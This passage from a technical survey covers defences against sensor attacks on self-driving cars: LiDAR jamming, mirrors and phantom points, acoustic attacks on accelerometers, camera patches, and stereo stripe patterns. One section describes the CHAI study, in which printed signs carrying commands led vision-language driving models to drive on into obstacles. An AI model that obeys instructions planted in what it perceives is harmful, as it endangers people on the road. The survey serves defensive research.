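| Stationary, PointPillars | 49.7 | 0.1 | 49.8 |
| Stationary, CenterPoint | 67.1 | 0 | 69.4 |
| Stationary, PV-RCNN | 44.0 | 0 | 49.8 |
| Driving, PointPillars | not recorded | 0.7 | 50.7 |
| Driving, CenterPoint | not recorded | 0.2 | 63.1 |
| Driving, PV-RCNN | not recorded | 0 | 53.8 |

With the best detector, the repair recovered 92 percent of the vehicles that jamming had erased in the stationary scenes and 73 percent in the driving scenes. The driving scenes have no clean recording for comparison, so it is unclear how many of the vehicles still missing would have been missed even without jamming. All the hand-marked objects were vehicles, so these results don't cover pedestrians, who are the harder case in a city because they return far fewer points.

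Yoshida and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not separately analyse the false objects that the network may create in the driving scenes. Their attacks used random pulses, not pulses shaped to fool the network. They argue that an attacker could not easily send different pulses to different receivers, because this would require several beams no more than a millimetre wide, aimed at a moving sensor from distances such as 100 metres. This seems right for a roadside attacker, but they did not test it.

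Processing speed is a smaller problem. PULSAR-Net takes roughly 32 milliseconds to process each frame on an RTX 5090, a high-end desktop graphics card. A car that could otherwise just stop in time from 50 km/h would hit the obstacle at about 9 km/h because of that delay alone. The team therefore suggests running the network only after a separate detector has spotted jamming. Such detectors have succeeded at least 90 percent of the time at cruising speed, so the repair would never start in some attacks. Carmakers also can't add the network to an ordinary LiDAR unless its manufacturer provides the waveforms.

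### Protecting motion sensors from sound and radio waves

Inertial sensors don't send out a signal, but they need protection too, because the vehicle uses their readings to check its position. A typical accelerometer contains a tiny mass on springs, and sound at the right pitch makes the mass vibrate. Trippel, Weisse and colleagues showed that attackers can use sound to make an accelerometer report values they choose, not just disable it.

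The attack exploits the sensor's sampling rate. If the sensor takes 1,000 readings a second and the mass vibrates 3,001 times a second, each reading falls at almost the same point in the vibration's cycle. The output looks like a slow sway that repeats once a second, which the software can mistake for real motion.

Trippel and colleagues propose two software remedies. The first takes readings at slightly random times, so that the vibration turns into noise instead of a believable motion. The second averages pairs of readings taken half a vibration period apart. If the true acceleration is a and the vibration adds b to the first reading, it subtracts b from the second, so the average is a. The second remedy works only if the designer knows the frequency at which the mass vibrates.

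Radio interference enters a sensor through its wiring. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK: Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities* that a wire acts as an antenna, most strongly when its length is about a quarter of the radio signal's wavelength. For a 10-centimetre wire, that is around 750 megahertz. Electronic filters weaken such signals but may let a strong one through. Metal shielding and sound-absorbing housings also help. They suit inertial sensors well because these measure the vehicle's own movement and, unlike LiDAR, don't need a view of the street.

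### When the echo is genuine

In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) fooled a 128-row LiDAR on the roof of a test car without transmitting anything. They used flat glass mirrors on adjustable stands, which cost about 60 dollars in total.

To add an object, the attacker angles a mirror so that it sends the LiDAR's beam on to something else. The light bounces off that object and returns by way of the mirror. The LiDAR assumes that light travels in a straight line, so it reports

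measured distance = distance to the mirror + distance from the mirror to the object

and places the object behind the mirror. In one of the team's scenarios, a mirror on a street corner reflects the beam onto the side of the turning car itself. If the mirror is 6 metres from both the LiDAR and the part of the car that the beam hits, a phantom appears 12 metres away. To remove an object, the attacker puts a mirror in front of it, tilted towards the sky or the ground. The beam never reaches the object, and the LiDAR records open space.

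Yahia and colleagues tested the effect of mirrors on a car running Autoware, an open-source driving system. The mirrors produced false objects, corrupted the car's map of free and occupied space, and triggered emergency braking.

None of the checks described so far would stop an attack that uses a mirror. The mirror returns no pulses when the LiDAR isn't firing, so PyCRA detects nothing. Random firing times and pulse fingerprints don't help, because the mirror reflects the LiDAR's own pulse, so the echo follows each firing and carries the right fingerprint. PULSAR-Net looks for identical pulses in every receiver, but mirrored echoes vary from beam to beam just as ordinary ones do. When a mirror hides an object, there may be no echo to check.

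Authentication confirms that a pulse came from the LiDAR itself, but it can't show whether a mirror redirected the pulse on its way back. Detecting the mirror takes other evidence, such as the geometry of the point cloud or data from another kind of sensor. The filter also has to handle accidental reflections, because shop windows, wet roads and polished car bodies can redirect a LiDAR's beams in the same way.

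## Filtering camera images

A camera only receives light, so an input filter has to rely on the image's content. Some filters change the whole image slightly to disrupt a pattern that an attacker has tuned to a particular neural network. Others look for the part the attacker altered and cover it.

### Rounding, smoothing and compression

The simplest filters remove detail. Reducing the colour depth rounds each pixel value to one of a smaller set of levels. Smoothing replaces each pixel with the average or median of its neighbours. JPEG compression divides the image into small blocks and rounds off the fine variation inside each one. All three rely on the attack depending on detail that the driving software does not need.

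Rounding pixel values to fewer levels can remove an attacker's small changes, but it can also enlarge them. An ordinary image has 256 levels per colour. With only 16, the levels are 17 apart. If an attacker lowers a value from 100 to 96, both round to 102 and the change disappears. But if the attacker lowers a value from 95 to 91, the rounded value drops from 102 to 85, so a change of 4 becomes a change of 17. If the pixel values are evenly spread, this happens to 4 pixels in 17, and the average change is still 4. The attack would therefore push a controller that adds up weighted pixel values about as far off course as before. Rounding may still break an attack on a real network, but the method doesn't guarantee it.

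Smoothing works better against changes that vary randomly from pixel to pixel, since averaging nine pixels cuts them to about a third of their size. It also removes real detail, such as the legs of a distant pedestrian. In a 640-pixel-wide image from a camera with a 74.5-degree view, a person 30 metres away is about 7 pixels wide and each leg about 2, so even light smoothing can blend the legs into the road.

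Printed patches are harder to filter out, because a patch that keeps working as the distance and light change is unlikely to be disrupted by mild compression. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested JPEG compression against ten patch attacks on YOLO-small, a fast object detector. Compression never changed the attack success rate by more than about 4 percentage points, and in three of the ten cases the rate went up.

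### Comparing the answers before and after

A transformation that fails to repair an image may still help to detect an attack. Feature squeezing runs the model twice and compares the results:

1. Run the model f on the image y as it arrived.
2. Transform the image, for example by reducing its colour depth, and run the model on the transformed copy T(y).
3. Add up the differences between the two outputs: d = ‖f(y) − f(T(y))‖₁
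4. Raise an alarm if d is above a threshold τ.

Suppose a classifier scores a clean stop sign as 95 percent "stop", 3 percent "speed limit" and 2 percent anything else. After smoothing, the scores are 90, 6 and 4 percent, so d is 0.05 + 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.1. An attacked sign might score 5, 92 and 3 percent before smoothing and 80, 15 and 5 percent after it, which makes d 1.54, where the maximum is 2. Any threshold between 0.1 and 1.54 separates these two signs.

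The test works only if the transformation damages the attack more than it damages the scene. If a patch survives the transformation, the model gives the same wrong answer twice, so d stays near zero and the filter passes the image. The JPEG results suggest that this would happen often with patches. A distant pedestrian whom the detector barely finds may also vanish from the smoothed copy and set off a false alarm. Running the model twice also roughly doubles the computing time.

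### Rebuilding the image with an autoencoder

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. If it is trained on pairs of damaged and clean images, it learns to rebuild the image without the damage. *DriveGuard* (Papachristodoulou, Kyrkou and Theocharides, 2021) describes an autoencoder for driving that sits between the camera and the perception model, which needs no retraining.

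The best version of DriveGuard processes the current frame and the previous one together. Shortcuts inside the network carry fine detail from the current frame directly to the later layers, which would otherwise lose it. Training minimises

loss = pixel error + 0.1 × (1 − structural similarity)

Pixel error is the mean squared difference between the filtered image and the clean one. Structural similarity compares their brightness, contrast and structure in small windows. The network preserved clean images better when trained on pixel error alone, and handled heavily damaged images better when trained on structural similarity alone. When trained on both measures, it handled both kinds of image reasonably well. One in four training images was clean, to teach the network to leave clean images unchanged.

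The team tested the filter on images from the CARLA simulator, most of them showing difficult weather or light, with five levels of damage from none to extreme. The damage consisted of several kinds of random noise, plus lines and blank areas. A standard segmentation model, DeepLabv3, then labelled every pixel as road, vehicle, pedestrian and so on.

| Filter | Pixels labelled correctly, average over all damage levels |
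|---|---|
| Median smoothing | 52.8% |
| Simple autoencoder | 52.9% |
| Bilateral smoothing, which preserves edges | 54.5% |
| Autoencoder with shortcuts, one frame | 61.5% |
| Autoencoder with shortcuts, two frames | 67.9% |

On clean images, the two-frame version matched the unfiltered model's pixel accuracy of 74.9 percent. The simple autoencoder reached only about 60 percent, so a car using it would label images less accurately on every ordinary drive. Pixel accuracy also overstates how well all of these filters work, because road and buildings fill most of a street image. A stricter score measures how well each labelled region overlaps the true one, on a scale from 0 to 1. On this score, the two-frame version averaged 0.30 and median smoothing 0.25.

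Only the two-frame version could restore blank areas, and in one example it recovered a missing lane line and arrow. It can do this when the previous frame shows what the current one lacks. Dirt on a lens covers the same pixels in both frames, so the earlier frame helps only with parts of the scene that have since moved behind the dirt.

Papachristodoulou and colleagues considered camera feeds corrupted by an ordinary fault or by an attacker who breaks into the car's software. They did not test patterns optimised to fool DeepLabv3, so their results are good evidence that the filter handles noise but provide little evidence about designed attacks. They report no run time.

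### Adding noise and removing it again

Diffusion purification uses a generative model, the kind of neural network that creates pictures by starting from noise and removing it in small steps. The filter begins with the camera image instead of pure noise:

1. Mix the image with random noise: x = √a · y + √(1 − a) · n
2. Let the model estimate the noise in x and remove a little of it.
3. Repeat until no noise is left, and pass the result on as z.

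Here n is random noise, and a, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the original image remains. If pixel values run from −1 to 1 and a is 0.9, the noise typically shifts a pixel by 0.32, which is about 40 of the usual 256 levels. This noise hides an attacker's change of 4 levels. The model then rebuilds the image to look like clean images, which do not contain the attacker's pattern.

The removal steps are essential, because adding noise without them can help an attacker. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) put adversarial patches on photos from ImageNet, a general image collection, and then added noise. The noise raised the patches' success rate against ResNet-18, an image classifier, from 46 to 78 percent. The rate rose for all ten classifiers tested, although it stayed below 11 percent for the two built on transformers, a newer network design. Grain in night images might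 help a patch in the same way, but none of the photos tested came from a car's camera.

It is difficult to choose a suitable noise level for street scenes. An adversarial patch has strong colours and large shapes, so weak noise leaves it recognisable and the model may rebuild it. Stronger noise can hide the patch, but a pedestrian 7 pixels wide disappears at a much lower noise level. The model may then fill the gap with empty pavement, because most stretches of pavement are empty.

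Repeated denoising also takes time. If one pass through the model took 20 milliseconds, ten passes would take 200 milliseconds, in which time a camera recording 20 frames a second would capture four frames.

### When cleaning makes things worse

*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) describes an attack that scratches the camera lens. Light passing through the scratch forms streaks in the image, which make the software misjudge distances. General image enhancement did not stop the attack and sometimes amplified it. A filter that removes lens flare reduced the error but risked removing real parts of the scene.

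The study concludes that an effective defence probably has to inspect the optical path. Tesla's visibility check does something similar for glare, fog and dust, but NHTSA is investigating its weaknesses.

### How to cut out a patch

A patch changes only part of the image. Wu and colleagues write this as

y = M ⊙ A(P) + (1 − M) ⊙ x

P is the printed pattern, and A represents all the changes in how it appears in the camera image, such as shrinking with distance or tilting. The mask M is 1 for pixels that show the patch and 0 elsewhere, x is the scene without the patch, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel.

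If a filter knew M, it could cut along the edge of the patch. It has to estimate M instead, in three steps:

1. Localization gives each area of the image a score for how much it resembles a patch.
2. Masking turns the scores into an estimated mask, M̂, usually with a threshold.
3. Filling replaces the masked pixels with something harmless, c, such as black or an average colour: z = (1 − M̂) ⊙ y + M̂ ⊙ c

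If the mask is too small, part of the patch keeps working, and if it is too large, the filter removes real objects from the image. Even a perfect mask does not restore what the patch covered, so the detector has to recognise a partly covered stop sign from what is left of it.

Local Gradients Smoothing (LGS) looks for places where brightness changes sharply from one pixel to the next, as it does in many patches. Instead of cutting these areas out, it turns them down:

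z = y ⊙ (1 − α·g)

Here g measures how sharp the change is, from 0 to 1, and α sets the strength of the filter. Lane markings, bicycle spokes and the lettering on signs also have sharp edges, so LGS weakens them.

Segment and Complete (SAC) trains a neural network to outline patches. The outline may have gaps, so a second step extends it to a full patch shape, typically a square, before the filter removes the area. PatchZero also trains a network to find altered pixels, and replaces them with the average pixel value. Jedi searches for areas with unusually high entropy, where pixels are hard to predict from one another.

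### How well patch removal works

Wu and colleagues compared several of these filters on YOLO-small. They digitally pasted patches onto stop signs and people in COCO, a public set of everyday photos, and onto traffic lights and cars in their own recordings. The table gives the percentage of images in which the attack succeeded, meaning the detector missed, mislabelled or badly misplaced the object. The last row gives mean average precision on clean COCO images.

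| Object and patch | No filter | JPEG | LGS | SAC | Jedi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, RP2 | 70.1 | 68.2 | 49.0 | 70.1 | 67.8 |
| Stop sign, smooth texture | 37.5 | 36.0 | 41.4 | 37.5 | 48.3 |
| Person, square | 58.7 | 56.7 | 29.8 | 12.4 | 33.2 |
| Person, rectangular | 68.5 | 67.4 | 56.3 | 63.5 | 58.7 |
| Traffic light, wide | 72.9 | 76.5 | 35.1 | 13.1 | 54.7 |
| Car, fixed position | 91.3 | 89.5 | 64.8 | 64.4 | 88.2 |
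| Precision on clean images | 56.2 | 53.7 | 47.2 | 55.8 | not measured |

SAC works very well against the square patches it was built for. It cut their success rate on people from 58.7 to 12.4 percent and barely affected detection on clean images. It did very little against rectangular patches on people. For all four stop-sign attacks in the study, its results were identical to the unfiltered detector's, so it apparently removed nothing that affected detection.

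LGS is less selective and helped against more kinds of patch, but it lowered precision on clean images by 9 points. Smooth patches, which lack the sharp edges and disorder that LGS and Jedi detect, became more effective when either filter was running.

The attackers in this comparison optimised their patches against the unfiltered detector, so the results apply to attackers who do not know about the defence. Adaptive attackers, who take the filter into account, have broken several filters of this type.

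Robust training also worked less well against unfamiliar attacks. After Wu and colleagues trained a detector on patched stop signs, attacks on stop signs succeeded at most 19 percent of the time, but rectangular patches on people still succeeded 67.6 percent of the time.

A filter can also flag a patch without removing it. Kumar and Agarwal trained simple classifiers to tell patched photos from clean ones. When the patch was in the training data, their best combination used image features from VGG16, an older network, and was right at least 99 percent of the time on COCO photos. For patches missing from the training data, features from a transformer worked better. A carmaker cannot know which patches its cars will encounter, so it should design the filter for patches missing from the training data.

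### Run time against the camera's clock

A camera recording 20 frames a second delivers one every 50 milliseconds. On a Jetson AGX Xavier, an embedded computer that Nvidia launched in 2018, the detector YOLO-small takes about 15 milliseconds to process a frame. Wu and colleagues report each defence's run time as a multiple of the detector's. If those multiples hold on the Jetson, the total times per frame, including detection, are as follows.

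| Defence | Multiple of the detector's time | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|
| LGS | 1.1 | 16 ms |
| SAC | 5.6 | 84 ms |
| JPEG | 6.7 | 100 ms |
| ObjectSeeker | 96.6 | 1.4 s |

Only LGS can process images as fast as the camera produces them. With SAC or JPEG, the car would have to skip frames, and each result would arrive late. A car that could otherwise just stop in time from 50 km/h would hit the obstacle at about 13 km/h with SAC's added delay and about 15 km/h with JPEG's. With ObjectSeeker, which uses many overlapping masks to give provable guarantees, the car would travel about 20 metres before the result arrived.

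Newer computers would shorten all of these times. JPEG is slow here mostly because the main processor does the compressing. A dedicated chip could do it much faster, but that would not make JPEG any better at stopping patches.

### A different detector for every frame

AdROD, the defence that Wu and colleagues built themselves, combines a transformed image with a changed detector. For each frame, it draws random numbers and uses them twice. A small network turns the numbers into slight adjustments to the detector's weights:

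Θ′ = Θ + B·A

Θ stands for the original weights. B and A are two thin matrices, which the network can generate quickly because they contain far fewer numbers than Θ. The same random numbers determine how AdROD shuffles the pixels within each 4 × 4 block, with a different order for each colour. During training, the network learns to produce detectors that work on their own shuffled images.

AdROD creates ten such detectors per frame. A patch that hides a stop sign from one detector may not hide it from another, so the detectors tend to disagree most about attacked objects. AdROD keeps the high-confidence detections and a few uncertain ones on which the detectors disagree most, then merges them with the original detector's results.

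By the definition used here, the shuffling is an input filter and the adjusted weights are not. Neither half achieves much without the other:

| Defence against one stop-sign patch | Attack success | Precision on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 56.2 |
| Shuffled pixels, unchanged detector | 83.4% | 13.2 |
| Shuffled pixels, detector trained for them | 49.8% | 47.6 |
| Varied weights only | 61.3% | 54.4 |
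| Both, keeping every detection | 19.5% | 42.4 |
| Both, with AdROD's selection and merging | 19.5% | 54.1 |

The ten digital attacks succeeded 8.8 to 28.8 percent of the time with AdROD, compared with 37.5 to 91.3 percent without a defence. SAC was better on traffic lights, and training on patched stop signs was slightly better on stop signs, but AdROD trains only on clean images and doesn't depend on one type of patch. When attackers knew how AdROD worked but not its random numbers, their highest success rate on the patched stop sign was 25.7 percent.

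In an outdoor test, a car with a camera approached a real stop sign with a printed patch on it, starting from 20 metres away. Without a defence, the patch had no effect on the detector beyond 12 metres, but it hid the sign in 78 percent of frames between 12 and 8 metres and in all frames between 8 and 4 metres. AdROD reduced the patch's average success rate to 2.5 percent. Patches were more successful in a third-party security challenge, where a different camera filmed the sign from a vehicle moving at 20 km/h. AdROD cut one patch's success rate from 76 to 31 percent and another's from 72 to 22 percent.

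Running ten detectors slows the Jetson to 5.4 frames a second, or 185 milliseconds per frame. A second version, AdROD-II, normally runs only the original detector and a tracker, at 68.7 frames a second. If a tracked object vanishes for three frames, AdROD-II starts the additional detectors one by one until one of them finds the object. During this search it averages 13.9 frames a second, or about 72 milliseconds per frame. This meets the 100-millisecond limit that Wu and colleagues take from other research, but it is slower than the camera's 50-millisecond frame interval. Because AdROD-II waits before adding detectors, the patch succeeded in 5.8 percent of outdoor frames, compared with 2.5 percent for the first version.

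Both versions try to recover hidden objects. They do not reject false ones, such as a projected stop sign.

### Signs that give orders

Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text and answers in text. Because these models can read text in camera images, an attacker can try to influence them with written commands. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) put printed commands in the camera's view and used an optimiser to choose the wording and colours.

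One of their targets was DriveLM, a research system that asks the model a series of questions about images from six cameras before choosing an action. In a typical scene, the car waits at a crossing while people walk across, and the correct answer is to brake. With GPT-4o as the model, the signs produced the attacker's chosen action in 81.8 percent of attempts. The rate was 81.9 percent on images the optimiser had never processed, against 2 percent without a sign. With InternVL2.5, a smaller open model, the rate on new images was 51 percent, but this reflects poor driving as much as the attack, because the model gave the attacker's answer 33 percent of the time with no sign present.

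The team also printed signs for tests with a small robot car that had another robot parked in its way. GPT-4o wrongly instructed the car to drive on in 88 percent of tests with the sign on the obstacle, 92.5 percent with it to the side, and about 4 percent without a sign. In one case, the model's output included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, but then cited a sign reading "PROCEED ONWARD" as evidence that it was safe.

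Pixel cleaning does not suit this attack, because the letters are large and clear and the sign looks ordinary, so there is no odd texture for LGS or SAC to find. A filter that changes colours might spoil some attacks, since the word "Proceed" failed in one colour scheme and worked in another. But when Burbano and colleagues tried to make DriveLM drive on, signs in plain colours still succeeded in 66 percent of cases, against 84 percent with optimised colours. A filter that erased all text would stop the attack, but it would also erase the lettering on real road signs and on the boards that road workers hold up.

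The CHAI paper proposes three defences and reports no tests of them in its main text:

- filters that look for commands in the image, in the model's answer or in both;
- further training to make the model ignore such commands;
- provable defences against patches, adapted to cover signs.

The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* also lists authentication as a helpful defence. Burbano and colleagues are more sceptical, because authentication needs a closed group of trusted senders, and on a public street a stranger with a handwritten sign may be warning of a real danger. They argue that the system has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate in its situation. The robot test suggests that checking the model's answer could help with this, because the answer contained both the collision risk and the order to drive on.

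GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 both date from 2024, and neither had special training for driving, so the success rates may not hold for current models. However, the underlying weakness persists in at least one newer model. The Decoder reports that when attackers had ten attempts, attacks on Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most powerful model when the article appeared, succeeded at least once in more than 30 percent of test cases. Those tests covered hidden instructions in general, not street signs.

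### Stripes that confuse stereo cameras

A stereo camera takes two pictures from slightly different positions and finds the same point in both. The nearer the point, the more it shifts between the pictures:

distance = f·B / d

Here f is the focal length in pixels, B is the gap between the two cameras, and d is the shift in pixels. With f = 1,000 and B = 30 centimetres, a shift of 30 pixels means a distance of 10 metres.

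To find d, the software tries different shifts and picks the one with the lowest matching cost C, the one at which the two pictures look most alike. Stripes look alike at several shifts. As *DepthVanish* (2025) puts it in a formula, for stripes that repeat every s pixels,

C(d) ≈ C(d + n·s) for any whole number n

If the stripes repeat every 10 pixels, shifts of 20, 30 and 40 pixels all match about equally well, so the software could place the object at 15, 10 or 7.5 metres. A car doing 40 km/h needs 8.8 metres to stop under hard braking. If the software places the object at 15 metres when the true distance is 10, the car seems to have 6 metres to spare but has just over one. If the software places it at 7.5 metres, the car brakes as if a crash were unavoidable.

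Researchers at the University of Florida and two Japanese universities tested simple visual patterns on several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, and found the same weakness in all of them. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system then placed part of the vehicle closer than it was, by enough to trigger a response such as automatic braking. A fence can have the same effect without an attacker.

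A plain repeating pattern does not always work. In *DepthVanish*, a small patch with such a pattern was 7 metres away, and its estimated distance was 7.1 metres, so an attacker using a small patch needs a more carefully designed pattern. The Florida team reports that a small pattern can be enough if the attacker places it well.

Cleaning the pixels doesn't help, because both cameras recorded the scene correctly. Smoothing softens the stripes but leaves their spacing unchanged. Removing the stripes would leave a blank surface with nothing for the software to match.

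The Florida researchers changed the matching step instead. They added a check to conventional algorithms that recognises repeated patterns and stops the software from choosing a wrong distance. Such a check could compare the best match with the second-best and report the distance as unknown if the two are nearly equal. They also modified AI models to respond differently to these patterns. They tested their approach in simulation and on a real vehicle, but the University of Florida gives no success rates, false-alarm rates or run times. The team will present the study at a security conference in November 2026.

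Neither change would necessarily help with damage to the camera itself. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, the attack worked on a commercial stereo camera with only one scratched lens.

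## Filtering LiDAR point clouds

A LiDAR beam stops at the first solid surface it hits, so a real car hides whatever is behind it and casts a shadow, a patch of road with no points. The number of points on the car depends on its size and distance. An attacker who injects a fake object has to reproduce these effects, and most point-cloud filters look for errors in them. The filters use the finished point cloud and usually the detector's list of objects, so they require no change to the sensor.

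### How many points a real object returns

Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020), in *Shadow-Catcher*, counted the points on labelled objects in KITTI, whose makers recorded it in Karlsruhe, Germany, with a 64-row LiDAR. These are the averages:

| Distance | Car | Pedestrian | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 4,858 | 1,187 | 1,718 |
| 5–10 m | 2,040 | 455 | 651 |
| 10–15 m | 865 | 207 | 263 |
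| 15–20 m | 405 | 99 | 125 |
| 20–25 m | 208 | 62 | 78 |
| 45–50 m | 36 | 16 | 12 |

The counts fall roughly with the square of the distance, because the beams spread apart both sideways and vertically.

In 2020, attackers could reliably inject about 200 points, all within a horizontal angle of 10 degrees. A real car 5 to 10 metres away returns about ten times as many. Object detectors still accepted phantom cars made from so few points, and Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) explained why in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*. They moved the points of 100 partly hidden cars from KITTI to an open spot 5 to 8 metres in front of the LiDAR. Three detectors (Apollo 5.0, PointPillars and PointRCNN) still recognised every car, nearly always with less than a 10 percent change in confidence. The result was the same for 100 cars that were originally more than 30 metres away.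 One set of 38 points fooled all three detectors.

Detectors have to accept cars with few LiDAR points, because distant and half-hidden cars return few points. These three detectors had not learned that an unobstructed car right in front of the sensor should return many. With more than 60 injected points, attacks succeeded over 80 percent of the time on all three.

Sun and colleagues tried robust training, retraining two of the detectors with phantoms in the training data, but it helped little. The attack success rate fell from 83.6 to 70.1 percent on PointPillars and from 88.3 to 79.7 percent on PointRCNN. Both detectors also became more than 10 percent worse at detecting the real cars that were hardest to see.

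### CARLO and the points behind the box

Sun and colleagues then built CARLO, a filter that checks each car after the detector has drawn a box around it. Picture a cone that starts at the LiDAR, just encloses the box and continues behind it. CARLO does the following:

1. Count the points in the cone that are in front of the box, inside it and behind it.
2. Compute g = points behind the box / all points in the cone.
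3. Keep the car if g is clearly low and delete it if g is clearly high.
4. If g is in between, divide the box into cells 25 centimetres wide and compute f = cells that a laser beam has passed through / all cells.
5. Delete the car if f is too high.

Suppose 2,000 beams hit a real car 7 metres away. A few more pass through its windows, and some hit the road in front. If an attacker instead puts a phantom of 200 points in the same place, the other 1,800 beams continue through the empty space. If a third of those go into the sky and never return, the remaining 1,200 come back from objects behind the phantom.

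| Points in the cone | Real car | Phantom |
|---|---|---|
| In front of the box | 100 | 100 |
| Inside the box | 2,000 | 200 |
| Behind the box | 40 | 1,200 |
| g | 2% | 80% |

The second ratio, f, works on the same principle. The visible side of a real car blocks the beams from reaching most of the cells inside the box, whereas the beams pass through most of a phantom.

Computing f takes about 100 milliseconds per car on an ordinary processor, and computing g takes about 5 milliseconds on a graphics card. But g is less reliable, because the detector's boxes are never exact and stray points from the road make the difference harder to detect. Using f only for the doubtful cases reduces the average to 8.5 milliseconds per car.

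The team added phantoms of up to 200 points to KITTI scenes. CARLO cut the average attack success rate to about 5.5 percent. For the largest phantoms, the rate fell from more than 95 percent to below 9.5 percent. At least 99.5 percent of the cars CARLO deleted were phantoms, and the rest were real cars at least 40 metres away. If each test scene held one phantom, CARLO deleted about one real car in every 200 sweeps, or one every 20 seconds at ten sweeps a second. Losing a distant car for a single sweep does little harm. CARLO also removed some of the detector's ordinary mistakes, such as a flower bed labelled as a car.

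The test against an adaptive attacker was less demanding, because the attacker could only move and rotate the phantom as a whole. The attacker tried to lower f by making the detector draw a smaller box, but these movements barely changed the box, so the attack failed. An attacker who could rearrange individual points might do better.

More points would also defeat CARLO. In the example, a phantom of 1,500 points would lower g to about 17 percent. Sun and colleagues say that at around 1,500 points, software can no longer tell the phantom from a real car, and braking is then the safer choice. In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) cite two attacks that have already exceeded that number: a laser attack from 2023 that injected up to 4,200 points and an electromagnetic one from 2025 that injected 16,000. CARLO's assumption may still hold for newer LiDARs with random firing times and pulse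 fingerprints, but it no longer holds for older ones.

Sun and colleagues also built the same physics into the detector. Before the detector runs, a second network processes the cloud from the sensor's viewpoint, where a sparse phantom stands out against its background, and scores every point. This cut the average attack success rate to 2.3 percent, but it requires retraining and lowered the detectors' precision by 2 to 3 points on moderately difficult real cars.

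### Why CARLO fails on pedestrians

CARLO's developers tested it only on cars. Hau and colleagues ran its two tests on real pedestrians and on phantom ones 6 metres from the LiDAR. The values of g for the two groups overlapped between 0.5 and 0.8, because a person fills so little of the cone that stray points from the surroundings dominate the count. The values of f did not separate the groups either. A pedestrian's box is so small that even 60 points fill it, so f was zero for most of both the dense and the thinned-out pedestrians.

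This matters in a city, where phantom pedestrians are easier to make and riskier to delete. According to the KITTI counts, 200 points are nearly enough to form a complete pedestrian at 10 to 15 metres. A filter strict enough to remove such a phantom may also remove a real pedestrian from the point cloud.

### Looking for the shadow

Hau and colleagues' filter, Shadow-Catcher, checks the road behind an object for a shadow, without using the object's own points. To confirm that real objects cast usable shadows, the team first marked shadows by hand in 120 KITTI scenes and found them for 597 of 607 objects. The rate was somewhat lower for pedestrians, at 41 of 45. The objects without shadows were directly in front of another object, such as a person standing in front of a car.

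To predict where the shadow should be, Shadow-Catcher draws lines from the LiDAR past the outer corners of the box. The length of the shadow follows from similar triangles:

l = d·h / (H − h)

Here d is the distance to the far side of the object, h its height and H the height of the LiDAR. A car 1.5 metres tall whose far side is 8 metres from a LiDAR mounted at 2 metres casts a shadow 24 metres long.

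Real shadows are not perfectly empty. Boxes are slightly too large, and branches or signs can hang over the road. Shadow-Catcher therefore examines only the lowest 20 centimetres above the ground, and gives each point there a weight according to its position:

w = 0.5^(s/α) · 0.5^(m/α)

s runs from 0 at the near end of the shadow to 1 at the far end, m runs from 0 on the centre line to 1 at the edge, and α sets how fast the weight falls. Points close behind the object and near the centre line count most, since they are the hardest to explain if the object is solid. The filter averages the weights, rescales the average to run from 0 to 1, and flags the object if the result exceeds 0.2.

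Hau and colleagues tested Shadow-Catcher on 600 KITTI scenes, 200 each with a phantom car, pedestrian or cyclist 5 to 8 metres ahead. They built the phantoms from recordings of real objects, cut down to 200 points. Shadow-Catcher detected 94 percent of them. It missed some that stood where the LiDAR had measured no road, because the area behind them was empty, as it would be behind a real object.

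The filter also flagged 6.9 percent of real objects. If these errors were independent, a sweep with ten real objects would contain at least one false alarm about half the time. False alarms usually occur when a larger object stands behind the flagged one and its points fall inside the expected shadow. Hau and colleagues consider this less serious because the filter still passes the larger object. That is not very reassuring in a city, where the filter could flag a child who steps out in front of a parked van. The car needs to detect the child, and the van may not even be in its path.

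Relying on shadows also lets an attacker make the filter delete a real person by putting false points into that person's shadow. Because the score is an average, a single point in the worst position is enough to flag an object with an otherwise empty shadow. Shadow-Catcher therefore runs a second check on everything it flags. The LiDAR still records the road behind a phantom as many dense clusters of points, whereas a few injected points form few clusters or none. A small classifier told the two apart with 96 percent accuracy. An attacker would need at least 200 points to make a real object with an empty shadow pass for a phantom, but fewer for the roughly 14 percent of real shadows that already contained clusters.

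The filter processes a real object in 3 to 6 milliseconds on average and a phantom in 17 to 20. Processing 30 people and vehicles on a street one after another would take more than 0.1 seconds.

The filter's short range is a bigger limitation. Beyond about 10 metres, the LiDAR's points on the road are so sparse that an attacker with 200 points can produce a convincing shadow too. A car braking hard, at 7 m/s², can stop within 10 metres only from speeds up to about 43 km/h. For a car travelling at 50 km/h, a phantom 12 metres away is outside the filter's reliable range but close enough to trigger an emergency stop. A LiDAR with more rows would extend the range, unless attackers' equipment improved as quickly.

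A phantom made with a large enough mirror would probably also pass both CARLO and Shadow-Catcher, although neither team tested mirrors. A mirror blocks the beams that hit it, so it leaves a real shadow, and the reflected object returns about as many points as it would at its apparent distance.

### Judging an object by its parts

Both filters rely on hand-written rules. In *Exorcising "Wraith"*, Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2023) instead trained a neural network to learn the relation between distance and density. They argue that a fixed rule cannot handle real cars that are close but have few points because they are partly hidden.

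Their filter also uses a weakness in how attackers work. An attacker tunes a phantom until the detector accepts the object as a whole, without checking that each part of it looks right. So the filter judges the parts:

1. Divide the space around the vehicle into upright columns, 1 metre by 1 metre.
2. Give the network the points in each column, with their positions, brightness and distance from the LiDAR.
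3. Let the network decide whether the column contains part of a real object. This is the column's objectness.
4. For each detected object, work out what share of its columns passed.
5. Delete the object if the share is no higher than a limit, such as 50 or 60 percent.

Nobody has to label new data to train the network, because public driving datasets already mark where the real objects are.

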